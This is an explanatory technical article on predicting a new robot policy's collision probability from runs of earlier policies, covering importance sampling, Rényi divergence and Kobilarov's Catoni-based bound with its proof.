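# Predicting a robot policy's collision probability from runs of earlier policies

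## The prediction problem: a new policy that has not yet been run

Policy search is a family of methods for improving a robot's controller through trial runs. An engineer fixes the form of the controller but leaves a few numbers unset, such as how hard the robot steers towards its goal and how strongly it turns away from an obstacle. These numbers are the policy parameters, written ξ, and a controller with its parameters filled in is a policy. The robot carries out its task with various values of ξ, a computer records how each run went, and an optimisation program (the optimiser) uses the record to find better values.

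Each round of this procedure produces a policy that has never controlled the robot. Running it and counting collisions is one way to estimate how often it collides. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization* (2015), Marin Kobilarov, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed using runs of earlier policies to calculate upper bounds on the new policy's expected cost and collision probability before it is run. He wanted statements that include both a bound and a confidence level, for example that the collision probability is below some value Y with 99% confidence.

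### The loop of runs and updates

Kobilarov's setting goes by the name of iterative stochastic policy optimisation. The optimiser does not hunt for the single best ξ. It keeps a probability distribution over ξ, the policy distribution π(ξ|ν), where ν stands for the numbers that fix the distribution. If the distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve, the usual choice in robotics), ν consists of its mean and its spread. The loop then has these steps:

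0. Choose a first policy distribution from a prior belief about what good controllers look like.
1. Draw M sets of policy parameters from the current distribution and execute one run with each.
2. Compute a new policy distribution from the M observed costs.
3. Compute a bound on the expected cost of the new distribution. Stop if the bound is below a threshold; otherwise go back to step 1 with the new distribution.

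When the search goes well, the distribution narrows around one good setting of the gains, or around several if the task has several good solutions and the distribution can have more than one peak.

The word "policy" can thus refer to either of two levels. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls them the upper-level policy, which draws the parameters, and the lower-level policy, which uses those parameters to choose the robot's actions. Below, "new policy" means the distribution that step 2 has just produced, and "earlier policies" means the distributions from previous iterations.

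The prediction problem arises because step 3 comes before any run of the new policy. The only available evidence comes from distributions that the optimiser has already replaced. Kobilarov places no restriction on the update rule in step 2 and sees two uses for the resulting bound. It can certify the output of an existing search method, which is all that the 2015 paper attempts, or a new search method can minimise the bound instead of an estimate of the cost.

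### Collision probability as an average cost

A run, written τ, is the whole sequence of the robot's states and control inputs. The engineer assigns each run a cost J(τ) between 0 and some ceiling b. This cost might combine the time taken with the control effort. The expected cost of a policy distribution ν, written J(ν), is the average of J(τ) over the runs the distribution could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

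Collisions fit the same scheme with a cruder cost. Let g(τ) be a quantity that is positive if the robot enters an obstacle at any moment of the run, and zero or negative if it stays clear throughout. Set the cost to 1 when g(τ) > 0 and to 0 otherwise. If a run collides with probability P, the expected value of this cost is

1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P.

If a run has cost 1 when it collides and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the collision probability. The average cost in a sample is the share of runs that collided, so 60 collisions in 200 runs give 60/200 = 0.30. Any method that bounds an expected cost therefore bounds a collision probability, with the ceiling b equal to 1.

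Each run is scored 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it does not, so a scrape at walking pace counts the same as a head-on crash, three impacts count the same as one, and a near miss counts as 0. The collision probability also depends on the length of the run. A robot that collides in 5% of one-minute runs will collide in a larger share of ten-minute runs, so a bound for the short task does not apply to the long one.

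### Randomness in the world and randomness in the gains

Two runs of the same policy distribution can end differently because the world differed. Wind pushed the robot, it started from a slightly different place, or the goal had moved. They can also differ because the optimiser deliberately drew different gains, in order to find out which work better. Kobilarov calls these natural and artificial stochasticity, and writes the probability of a run together with its parameters as a product:

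p(τ, ξ | ν) = p(τ | ξ) · π(ξ | ν).

The factor π(ξ|ν) is the distribution from which the gains ξ are drawn, and p(τ|ξ) is the distribution of the trajectory τ given those gains. The gains are drawn once per run. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that, in this kind of exploration, the controller then stays deterministic until the run ends, so the same state always leads to the same action.

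Only one of the two factors, π(ξ|ν), has a known formula. The optimiser chose it, so a computer can evaluate it exactly for any ξ. The other, p(τ|ξ), depends on the tyres, the air and the sensor noise, so nobody can write it down for a physical robot. *Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control (PAC-NMPC)* (Polevoy, Kobilarov and Moore, 2022) presents a method that applies Kobilarov's bound while the robot is moving. The method requires an explicit formula for the policy distribution but only samples from the dynamics, which can come from a black-box simulator or the robot itself.

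Because the gains are drawn at random from a policy distribution, the collision probability is an average over gains as well as gusts. If half of the draws give controllers that collide in 2% of runs and the other half give controllers that collide in 18%, the distribution has a collision probability of 10%, although no single controller in it does. An operator who finishes training and installs one fixed set of gains, usually the mean, is therefore not running the distribution that the figure describes. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, because their aircraft executes only the mean. They add a last iteration that cuts the distribution's spread to a small preset value, which makes the guarantee describe the executed controller more accurately and often makes it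 tighter as well.

### Why use runs of other policies

An estimate about a policy is on-policy if it uses runs of that policy and off-policy if it uses runs of other policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists earlier trials, parallel workers and human demonstrations as sources of off-policy data. In the loop above, the data are runs from previous iterations, often only the recent ones. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, 2025) studies a search method that combines new runs with those from a window of the latest iterations. It uses the same kind of data, but to speed up learning rather than for certification.

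An on-policy estimate is simpler and needs fewer assumptions, but the main objection to it is the effort involved. In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) list what a single real trial may require: setting up the scene, resetting it, recovering from failures, operating the hardware and having a person watch. This effort multiplies with the number of candidate policies and development iterations. If a search takes 30 iterations and each new policy is tested in 200 runs, the tests alone take 6,000 runs. In practice, researchers run far fewer. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that policies in manipulation, the branch of robotics concerned with grasping and moving objects, are typically compared using 20 to 30 real trials. A policy that collides in 3% of its runs has about a 40% chance of completing 30 such trials without a collision.

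Measuring a policy's collision probability by running it also causes collisions. Testing a policy that collides in 30% of runs would cause about 60 collisions in 200 runs. In *Using Data-Driven Domain Randomization to Transfer Robust Control Policies to Mobile Robots*, Sheckells, Garimella and colleagues wanted a numerical safety guarantee before they ran a new policy on their physical vehicle, a one-fifth-scale car driving at up to 6.5 metres per second. The policy had eight tunable parameters. They fitted a simulator to about 30 minutes of manual driving, then used it to train the policy and compute the guarantee.

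Predicting from earlier runs is less useful when a good simulator is available, since simulated collisions cause no damage and another 200 runs may take only seconds. Kobilarov's experiments are all simulated, so the new policy could always have been run directly. Off-policy prediction is most useful when the runs are physical or a planner has too little time for another batch. It also helps an optimiser compare many candidate distributions without sampling from each.

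If a new policy drives the robot into situations that no earlier run reached, the old runs contain no data on the outcome. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that off-policy evaluation helps to select policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logged data do not support. Many off-policy methods also need to know how probable each recorded choice was under the policy that made it. Deng and colleagues note that robot datasets rarely include this. Such datasets mix runs from human operators, scripted controllers and old software versions. Iterative policy search has an advantage over most robot data here, because the optimiser drew every choice of ξ from a recorded distribution, so the probabilities can be looked up.

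### Roots in control analysis and learning theory

Control engineers were judging controllers by random sampling long before 2015. Ray and Stengel (1993), in *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness*, introduced the probability of instability as a measure of how well a control system withstands uncertainty, and demonstrated it on a controller for a flexible robot arm. Engineers had earlier aimed for a controller that works for every admissible value of the uncertain quantities. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) explains that they moved away from this aim because the worst-case problem is often computationally intractable and the tractable approximations can be overly cautious. The paper uses a function equivalent to the 0-or-1 cost, which equals 0 if a design meets its specification under a sampled disturbance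 and 1 if it does not. The function's expected value is the "probability of violation", and the average over N independent samples estimates it.

Alamo and colleagues have a function that gives the result of any design under any sampled disturbance, so they can test a new design against old disturbances. This is not possible when a physical robot learns a new policy, because nobody can reproduce the gusts from earlier runs to test the new gains. From the earlier runs, we know only the outcomes of the gains that were used.

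Kobilarov took inequalities from statistical learning theory that limit how far the average of a finite sample is likely to stray from the true expected value. These results are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because they hold with a stated confidence ("probably") and allow a margin of error ("approximately"). They suit robotics because they do not require linear dynamics, convex costs or Gaussian noise.

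### The running example: a point robot with three gains

Kobilarov illustrates the method on a robot reduced to a point mass, which has to reach a goal among circular obstacles. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v. At each time step of length Δt the controller applies an acceleration u, the world adds a random disturbance w, and the state changes according to

new p = p + Δt·v + ½Δt²·(u + w)

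new v = v + Δt·(u + w).

The robot collides if its distance from the centre of an obstacle falls below that obstacle's radius. The controller is a sum of three terms:

u = kp·(p′ − p) + kd·(v′ − v) + ko·φ.

Here p′ and v′ are the desired position and velocity at the goal, and φ is an avoidance force that depends on the robot's state and the obstacles. It might, for instance, rotate the velocity vector away from the obstacles. The gain kp sets how strongly the robot pulls towards the goal, kd how strongly it damps its motion, and ko how strongly it avoids obstacles. These three gains are the policy parameters, ξ = (kp, kd, ko).

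The natural randomness comes from the starting state, the disturbances and the goal, which all follow Gaussian distributions. The artificial randomness is a Gaussian over the three gains, with mean μ and covariance matrix S, which describes the spread of each gain and how the gains vary together. In this example, ν therefore consists of nine separate numbers, three in μ and six in S.

For step 2 Kobilarov uses reward-weighted regression, a method that Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, trace to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and by Peters and Schaal in 2007. After M runs with parameters ξ₁ to ξ_M, each run receives a weight that falls exponentially with its cost:

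wⱼ = exp(−β·J(τⱼ)).

Dividing each weight by the sum of all M weights gives normalised weights w̄ⱼ, which add up to 1. The new mean and covariance are the weighted versions of the ordinary formulas:

μ = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ·ξⱼ

S = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ·(ξⱼ − μ)(ξⱼ − μ)ᵀ.

The sums go over the M runs, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a three-by-three matrix. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two runs, the first with kp = 0.8 and cost 2, and the second with kp = 1.6 and cost 4. With β = 1, the first run gets about 7.4 times the weight of the second, and the new mean of kp is about 0.90, compared with 1.2 for an unweighted average. *Weighted Maximum Likelihood for Controller Tuning* (2022) notes that, with the same exponential weighting, a higher β makes the update greedier. Kobilarov adapts β during the search.

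These formulas do not ensure that the new policy is safer than the last. The weights depend on J alone, so a collision affects the update only to the extent that J penalises it. Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward-weighted regression improves steadily and reaches the best possible policy, but their proof assumes exact averages and an unrestricted choice of policy. They also show that transforming the rewards, as exponential weights do, can change which policy is optimal. The proof does not cover an update that fits a Gaussian to a finite batch of exponentially weighted runs, which is a good reason to check each new policy separately.

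Kobilarov collects M = 200 runs per iteration. He probably did not tune the starting gains carefully. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Sample Complexity Bounds for Iterative Stochastic Policy Optimization*, he replied to questions about the flight examples in the same paper that he always set the mean of the starting gains to 1. The point robot's first policy collides in about 30% of its runs. After one pass through step 2, the optimiser has 200 triples of gains with their costs, about 60 of them from runs that ended in a collision, and a new Gaussian from which it has not yet drawn any controllers.

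## Reweighting old runs to stand for new ones

The point robot's first 200 runs, which included 60 collisions, used a policy that the optimiser has since replaced. The new policy draws from much the same range of gains, but in different proportions. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting each old run as more or less than one run, depending on how much more or less often the new policy would choose that run's gains than the old policy did.

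Suppose first that there are only two controllers, a cautious one that collides in 10% of its runs and a bold one that collides in 50%. The old policy picks each with probability 0.5. In 200 typical runs, the cautious controller has 10 collisions in 100 runs and the bold one has 50 in 100. The new policy picks the cautious controller with probability 0.9 and the bold one with probability 0.1. A cautious run should therefore count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and a bold run 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The reweighted share of collisions is

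(10 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.14.

This equals the new policy's true collision probability, 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50, although nobody has run the new policy. The factors 1.8 and 0.2 are likelihood ratios.

### Why the robot's dynamics drop out

Gains vary continuously, so integrals take the place of these sums. The expected cost of the new policy ν is

J(ν) = ∫∫ J(τ) · p(τ|ξ) · π(ξ|ν) dτ dξ.

Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's density, π(ξ|ν₀), leaves the value unchanged:

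J(ν) = ∫∫ J(τ) · [π(ξ|ν) / π(ξ|ν₀)] · p(τ|ξ) · π(ξ|ν₀) dτ dξ.

The last two factors together are the probability density of a run under the old policy. The right-hand side is therefore an average over old runs, in which the ratio in square brackets multiplies each cost. With w(ξ) for that ratio, the estimate from M old runs is

(1/M) · Σⱼ J(τⱼ) · w(ξⱼ).

The unknown factor p(τ|ξ) does not appear in w. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, show the cancellation in a single fraction:

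[π(ξ|ν) · p(τ|ξ)] / [π(ξ|ν₀) · p(τ|ξ)] = π(ξ|ν) / π(ξ|ν₀).

Both remaining densities have known formulas. The dynamics affect the estimate only through the recorded outcomes. The cancellation requires the same p(τ|ξ) in the numerator and denominator, so the robot and its surroundings must behave as they did in the old runs. The old policy must also assign nonzero density to every gain that the new policy can draw. Gaussians always meet this condition in theory, since their density is never zero.

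In an example with one gain, the old distribution is N(1, 0.5²), a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the new distribution is N(1.3, 0.4²). An old run with gain 0.5 then counts as 0.28 of a run, one with gain 1.0 as 0.94, and one with gain 1.3 as 1.50.

### Ratios without a ceiling

The reweighted average is correct in expectation, but a single batch can be far off if a few runs have very large ratios. Whether the ratio has a ceiling depends on the two spreads. Let s0 be the old standard deviation, s1 the new one and Δ the shift of the mean. If the new distribution is narrower than the old one, Metelli and colleagues show that the ratio never exceeds

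(s0/s1) · exp(Δ² / (2(s0² − s1²))).

In the example this is 2.06, at a gain of 1.83. The ratio grows without limit in the direction of the shift if the mean has moved and the spreads are equal, and in both directions if the new distribution is wider.

This matters because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, depends on the largest value that a single sample can take. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, apply it to reweighted samples. For costs between 0 and 1, the error is at most

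W · √(ln(2/δ) / (2M))

with probability 1 − δ, where W is the largest possible ratio. With 200 runs and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.096 for direct runs of the new policy, where W = 1. If three independent gains each change as in the example, W is 2.06³, or about 8.75, and the margin rises to 0.84. That is useless for a probability. If the spread stays at 0.5 instead of shrinking to 0.4, W is infinite and there is no bound at all. Bernstein's inequality relies more on the variance and gives a margin of about 0.37 in the first case, but it also contains W and fails in the second. (Both calculations treat the new policy as fixed before the runs took place.)

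Cortes and colleagues also consider old and new distributions with the same mean but spreads of 1 and 10, respectively. Few old samples lie far from the mean, but those that do have enormous ratios. In a batch of m samples, the most extreme one has a ratio on the order of m^0.99 and can outweigh nearly all the others combined. In their classification experiment, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples when the old spread was 0.3 times the new one, while learning was fairly rapid at 0.75 times.

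The opposite failure occurs when the spreads are equal but the means are far apart. If the mean gain moves by five standard deviations, an old run at the centre of its distribution has a ratio of e^−12.5, or about 0.000004. Almost every batch then contains only negligible ratios, so the estimated collision probability is close to zero. The estimated probability of a collision-free run is also close to zero, although the two should sum to 1. An engineer who looks only at the collision estimate could mistake this for evidence that the robot is very safe. A simple check is to average the ratios, since their expected value is 1.

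### The mean square of the ratio

A ratio without a ceiling can still have a finite mean square. Under the old policy, the mean of w is

∫ w(ξ) · π(ξ|ν₀) dξ = ∫ π(ξ|ν) dξ = 1,

and its mean square is

∫ w(ξ)² · π(ξ|ν₀) dξ = ∫ π(ξ|ν)² / π(ξ|ν₀) dξ.

The Rényi divergence of order 2, written D2, is the natural logarithm of the last integral. The ratio therefore has mean square e^D2 and variance e^D2 − 1, as Cortes and colleagues state in their first lemma. (They use base-2 logarithms and write 2^D2, which is the same number.) If the two policies are identical, D2 is 0 and every ratio is 1. The more the policies differ, the larger e^D2 becomes.

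Kobilarov builds his bound on this quantity. No cost exceeds the ceiling b, so the mean square of cost times ratio is at most b²·e^D2. For collisions, b is 1 and the limit is e^D2. This limit can be far above the true mean square, because runs without a collision add nothing to it. In the two-controller example, e^D2 is 1.64, while the mean square is 0.17.

Some inequalities require a finite mean square but not a ceiling. Metelli and colleagues use one, Cantelli's inequality, to get a margin of b·√((1 − δ)·e^D2 / (δM)). For the three gains with 200 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.51, and it rises only to 0.53 if the spread stays at 0.5. The bound now exists in both cases but is too wide to be much use, mainly because the margin depends on 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). Kobilarov uses Catoni's robust average to get a margin that depends on log(1/δ).

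### The Gaussian formula

For one gain with Gaussian distributions, the integral has an exact solution:

e^D2 = s0² / (s1 · √(2s0² − s1²)) · exp(Δ² / (2s0² − s1²)).

The first factor is the penalty for changing the spread, and the second is the penalty for moving the mean. In the example, 2s0² − s1² = 0.50 − 0.16 = 0.34, so the first factor is 1.07, the second is exp(0.09/0.34) = 1.30, and their product is about 1.40. If three independent gains each change in this way, the combined factor is the cube of that product, or about 2.72 when calculated from the unrounded value.

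The formula holds only if s1² is below 2s0²; otherwise the mean square is infinite. The new standard deviation must therefore stay below about 1.41 times the old one. (Metelli and colleagues once print this limit as twice the old standard deviation, but the formula in their own appendix gives 1.41.)

When gains vary together, matrices replace the single numbers. With S₀ and S₁ for the old and new covariance matrices, d for the vector of shifts and vertical bars for determinants, Kobilarov's general formula becomes

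e^D2 = |S₀| / √(|S₁| · |2S₀ − S₁|) · exp(dᵀ (2S₀ − S₁)⁻¹ d).

The condition on the spread now applies to every combination of kp, kd and ko. If any combination has at least twice its old variance, the mean square is infinite, even if each gain meets the condition on its own. D2 also depends on the order of the two policies, so it is a distance only in a loose sense. Swapping old and new in the one-gain example gives 4.38 instead of 1.40.

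### How many runs still count

Dividing the number of runs by e^D2 gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of direct runs of the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate. For one gain in the example, e^D2 is about 1.40, so 200 old runs are worth about 143 new ones. For three gains, it is about 2.72, so the 200 runs are worth about 73. This is a rule of thumb because it ignores which runs ended in a collision.

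In the table, the old distribution is N(1, 0.5²) and the new mean is 1.3, and only the new spread varies. The last column assumes three independent gains that all change in the same way.

| New spread | Largest ratio, one gain | e^D2, one gain | Effective runs out of 200, one gain | Effective runs out of 200, three gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.10 | 2.24 | 89 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 2.06 | 1.40 | 143 | 73 |
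| 0.5 | no limit | 1.43 | 140 | 68 |
| 0.6 | no limit | 2.12 | 94 | 21 |
| 0.7 | no limit | about 29,000 | below 1 | below 1 |

When the new distribution is as wide as the old one instead of narrower, the ratio no longer has an upper bound, but the effective number of runs hardly changes. That number falls sharply when the new spread increases from 0.6 to 0.7, close to the limit of 0.707. Policy search normally narrows the distribution, which is safer than widening it, but narrowing it too fast also leaves few effective runs. With three gains, a new spread of 0.2 leaves only 18. Metelli and colleagues point out that a search may sometimes need to widen its distribution, for instance if it began with too little exploration.

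### Weights that add up to one

The plain estimate can exceed 1 even when it represents a probability, because the ratios in a batch may not average exactly 1. Self-normalised weights fix this by dividing each ratio by the sum of all ratios in the batch instead of by M. The weights then add up to 1, so the estimate stays between 0 and b.

Normalising the weights biases the estimate, so its expected value is no longer exactly the new policy's cost. Metelli and colleagues show that the bias is at most the smaller of b·√((e^D2 − 1)/M) and 2b. For the three gains and 200 runs, this limit is 0.09. Normalising also doesn't restore missing information. Cortes and colleagues observe that when the two means are far apart, the largest weight dominates the sum of all the others, so the estimate depends on practically one run.

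Polevoy and colleagues use self-normalised weights when they optimise Kobilarov's bound in their controller, PAC-NMPC. But Kobilarov proved the bound for plain ratios, by multiplying the expectations of independent terms. Self-normalising divides the weights by a common sum, which makes every term depend on all the others, so the 1 − δ guarantee does not automatically hold for a bound with self-normalised weights.

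### More parameters, fewer effective runs

For independent gains, the values of e^D2 multiply. The car policy of Sheckells and colleagues has eight gains. If every gain changes as in the example, the product is about 14.5, which leaves 14 effective runs out of 200. With twenty gains, the product is about 800, which leaves less than one effective run.

The growth depends on how far the whole distribution moves, so it is not inevitable. If the spread s stays the same for every gain, e^D2 is exp(D²/s²), where D is the straight-line distance between the old and new means. A total shift of one standard deviation gives e^D2 = 2.72 whether there are three parameters or ten thousand. But with ten thousand parameters, each can move by only 1% of its standard deviation if all move equally, so the optimiser has to take very small steps to keep the old runs useful.

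Metelli and colleagues had this problem with neural networks. Their search method, POIS, has two versions, one that draws parameters once per run and one that draws random actions at every step. With simple linear policies, the parameter version did better overall. With a network of three layers of 100, 50 and 25 neurons, small parameter changes had an extreme effect on e^D2, and the updates became too conservative. They replaced the exact divergence with an estimate of the effective sample size and split the parameters into independent groups. The parameter version still had a lower average score than the action version on all four tasks, such as 4,428 against 4,843 for balancing a pole on a cart.

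### Ratios over actions multiply with time

A policy that draws a random action at every step needs a different ratio. The dynamics cancel here too, but what remains is a product with one factor per step:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)] × … ,

where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ the action. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced the name "curse of horizon" for the resulting growth. If the ratio at each step has a mean square of 1.05, whatever happened before, the mean square of the product after 100 steps is 1.05^100, or about 130. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 100 steps in five seconds, and 200 such runs are worth about 1.5 direct ones.

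Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a case in which this loss is unnecessary. There is one state with two actions. The old policy chooses between them at random, and the new policy always takes the first. After 20 steps, only about one old run in a million matches the new policy's actions. That run has a ratio of about a million, and all other runs have a ratio of zero. Yet a modest number of steps would show what each action does, because every step starts from the same state.

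Simulation may not reveal the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the product is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes put the 64-step variance below the 32-step variance, although the true 64-step variance is about 80,000 times larger. The episodes responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the simulation.

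Kobilarov's setting avoids this product because the optimiser draws the gains once per run. For the point robot, e^D2 depends on three gains, however long the run lasts. The advantage shrinks if the number of parameters grows with the length of the run. In PAC-NMPC, ξ is a planned sequence of control inputs, so a plan with two inputs per step and 50 steps has 100 parameters. Polevoy and colleagues calculate the feedback gains from each sampled plan, so the gains don't add to the number of parameters.

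### What the alternatives require

One remedy that takes little computation is to weight what happens at each step only by the ratios up to that step. A collision at step 30 is then weighted by a product of 30 ratios instead of 100. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes that this often lowers the variance, especially in long runs. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the variance need not fall for runs of finite length, and gives conditions under which it does. According to *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017), the number of runs needed for a fixed improvement can double with every added step even when the weights are self-normalised.

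*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, replaces the product of t ratios with its t-th root. In the paper's model, where the logarithms of the ratios are independent and Gaussian, the variance of the root falls as t grows, while the variance of the product grows exponentially. However, weighting old runs by the root no longer gives the average over new runs. That may be acceptable when the goal is steadier training, but it rules out using the method to certify a collision probability.

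The larger gains come from using the state. Marginalised importance sampling compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, so it can combine data from runs that reach the same state by different routes. Fitted-Q evaluation learns a function that predicts the future cost from each state and action. Both methods need the old data to cover the new policy's states and actions, but not its whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie explain that marginalised importance sampling also requires families of functions that contain the true visit ratios and the true future costs. Fitted-Q evaluation usually requires Bellman completeness, which means that applying the method's update step to any function in the family gives another function in the family. Without this condition, fitted-Q evaluation can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter family that contains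 the right answer. Choosing a richer family does not reliably help, because it may violate the condition more than a smaller one.

Learned models are another option. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), which lists robotics among its applications, trains a diffusion model on logged runs and joins short generated pieces into long synthetic runs of the new policy. It proves an exponential reduction in variance compared with generating whole runs at once, under assumptions it calls mild. The accuracy of a collision rate estimated from these runs depends on how accurately the model reproduces collisions. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) instead designs the data-collecting policy to reduce the variance of the later estimate. That suits a planned evaluation better than policy search, where the next policy depends on runs that have not yet happened.

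Methods that pool data by state also rely on the Markov property, which requires the current state to contain everything from the past that affects the future. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) identifies a time-invariant form of this property as the key to breaking the curse. For a robot in gusty wind, position and velocity may not be enough, because a gust that began a second ago is still pushing the robot. Plain importance sampling does not use the state, so it remains valid here. With three gains and moderate updates, it also leaves enough effective runs.

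## An upper bound that tolerates very large weights

In the earlier example with three gains and 200 runs, Kobilarov's bound has a margin of 0.29 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.51 for Cantelli's. It replaces the plain reweighted average with a damped one, using a function that Olivier Catoni introduced for estimating averages from data with extreme values.

### The bound and its three parts

The data come from a window of L earlier policies, ν₀ to ν_L−1, with M runs of each. Every run contributes its cost multiplied by its likelihood ratio,

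ℓᵢⱼ = J(τᵢⱼ) · π(ξᵢⱼ|ν) / π(ξᵢⱼ|νᵢ),

where i numbers the policies and j the runs. Proposition 1 of Kobilarov's paper states that, with probability 1 − δ,

J(ν) ≤ min over α > 0 of { Ĵ(α) + (α/(2L)) · Σᵢ bᵢ²·e^D2(ν‖νᵢ) + log(1/δ)/(αLM) },

where

Ĵ(α) = (1/(αLM)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(α·ℓᵢⱼ) and ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2).

All logarithms are natural, bᵢ is an upper bound on the cost at iteration i, and D2(ν‖νᵢ) is the Rényi divergence between the new policy and policy i.

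The bound is the sum of Ĵ(α), the robust estimate of the new policy's expected cost, and a margin made up of two terms. The divergence term, which contains D2, grows as the new policy differs more from the earlier ones. The sampling term, log(1/δ)/(αLM), shrinks with more runs and grows with the confidence level.

Increasing the positive number α damps large weights more strongly and reduces the sampling term, but it increases the divergence term.

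### What Catoni's function does to a large weight

ψ(x) is almost equal to x when x is small but grows only logarithmically when x is large, where doubling x adds about 1.4 to ψ(x). The table shows the effect on a run that ended in a collision, with α = 0.05. The last column is ψ(α·ℓ)/α, the number of collisions the run counts for in the robust estimate.

| Likelihood ratio | α·ℓ | ψ(α·ℓ) | Collisions counted |
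|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04998 | 0.9996 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0998 | 1.997 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.916 | 18.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.918 | 58.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7.171 | 143 |

Among 2,000 runs, one collision with a ratio of 1,000 would raise the plain average by 0.5 but the robust estimate by only 0.07.

The robust estimate never exceeds the plain reweighted average. The exponential function has the series

e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … ,

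so 1 + x + x²/2 is at most e^x when x is zero or positive. Taking logarithms gives ψ(x) ≤ x. Each run therefore contributes ψ(α·ℓ)/α ≤ ℓ, and the same holds for the average.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether Ĵ(α) is small enough for the bound to be informative. Kobilarov replied that its smoothing effect should keep it small and that the simulations illustrated this. The inequality is a firmer basis for an answer, because it shows that Ĵ(α) cannot exceed the ordinary estimate, so the bound's usefulness depends on the margin.

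In the point-robot experiment the two estimates nearly coincided, which Kobilarov called surprising. Judging by the table, the likely reason is that with α around 0.05, a ratio has to reach about 20 before the damping removes even a tenth of it, and moderate policy updates rarely produce such ratios. Catoni's function therefore helps mainly when an unusual batch contains very large ratios.

Catoni's own estimator is slightly different. As Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, defines it, the estimate of a mean is the value θ that solves

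Σⱼ ψ(α·(Yⱼ − θ)) = 0,

where the Yⱼ are the data and ψ has a mirror-image branch for negative numbers. Far-off values on either side then have limited influence. In experiments with mixtures of two or three Gaussians, this made confidence intervals more than 25% narrower for some realistic sample sizes between 100 and 2,000.

Kobilarov evaluates the sum at θ = 0 instead of solving the equation. This is simpler, but the margin then depends on the mean square of the data rather than the variance, which is smaller.

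### The proof, line by line

The proof bounds the probability that the true cost exceeds the robust estimate by t or more. The new policy ν and the value of α are both fixed before the runs take place. Let n = LM be the total number of runs, and let V be the average of bᵢ²·e^D2(ν‖νᵢ) over the window.

Markov's inequality says that a random quantity that is never negative, with mean m, reaches a value k with probability at most m/k. Kobilarov applies it to an exponential:

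P(J(ν) − Ĵ(α) ≥ t) = P(exp(αn(J(ν) − Ĵ(α))) ≥ exp(αnt)) ≤ exp(−αnt) · E[exp(αn(J(ν) − Ĵ(α)))].

This combination of an exponential with Markov's inequality is called the Chernoff bound. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) uses it throughout to turn averages into statements with a confidence level.

By definition, αn·Ĵ(α) is the sum of all the ψ(α·ℓᵢⱼ). The exponential of a sum is a product, and for independent runs the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. The expectation on the right therefore equals

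exp(αn·J(ν)) · Πᵢ Πⱼ E[exp(−ψ(α·ℓᵢⱼ))].

(Runs from different iterations are not fully independent, because the optimiser uses one batch to choose the policy for the next. The argument still works if one takes the batches in turn, each conditional on the earlier ones, and keeps the divergence term inside the expectation.)

The next line uses the special form of ψ. Since exp(−ψ(x)) equals 1/(1 + x + x²/2), it satisfies

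exp(−ψ(x)) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2.

To check this, multiply the two polynomials: (1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) = 1 + x⁴/4, which is never below 1. Now put x = α·ℓᵢⱼ and take expectations. Reweighting makes the mean of ℓᵢⱼ equal to J(ν), so

E[exp(−ψ(α·ℓᵢⱼ))] ≤ 1 − α·J(ν) + (α²/2)·E[ℓᵢⱼ²] ≤ exp(−α·J(ν) + (α²/2)·E[ℓᵢⱼ²]).

The last step uses the inequality 1 + y ≤ e^y, which holds for every real y. Multiplying over all n runs produces the factor exp(−αn·J(ν)), which cancels the earlier factor exp(αn·J(ν)). The right-hand side then no longer contains the unknown true cost, only mean squares.

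Each of these is at most bᵢ²·e^D2(ν‖νᵢ), the limit from the previous section, so the whole bound becomes

P(J(ν) − Ĵ(α) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−αnt + nα²V/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = αV/2 + log(1/δ)/(αn),

which is the sum of the divergence term and the sampling term.

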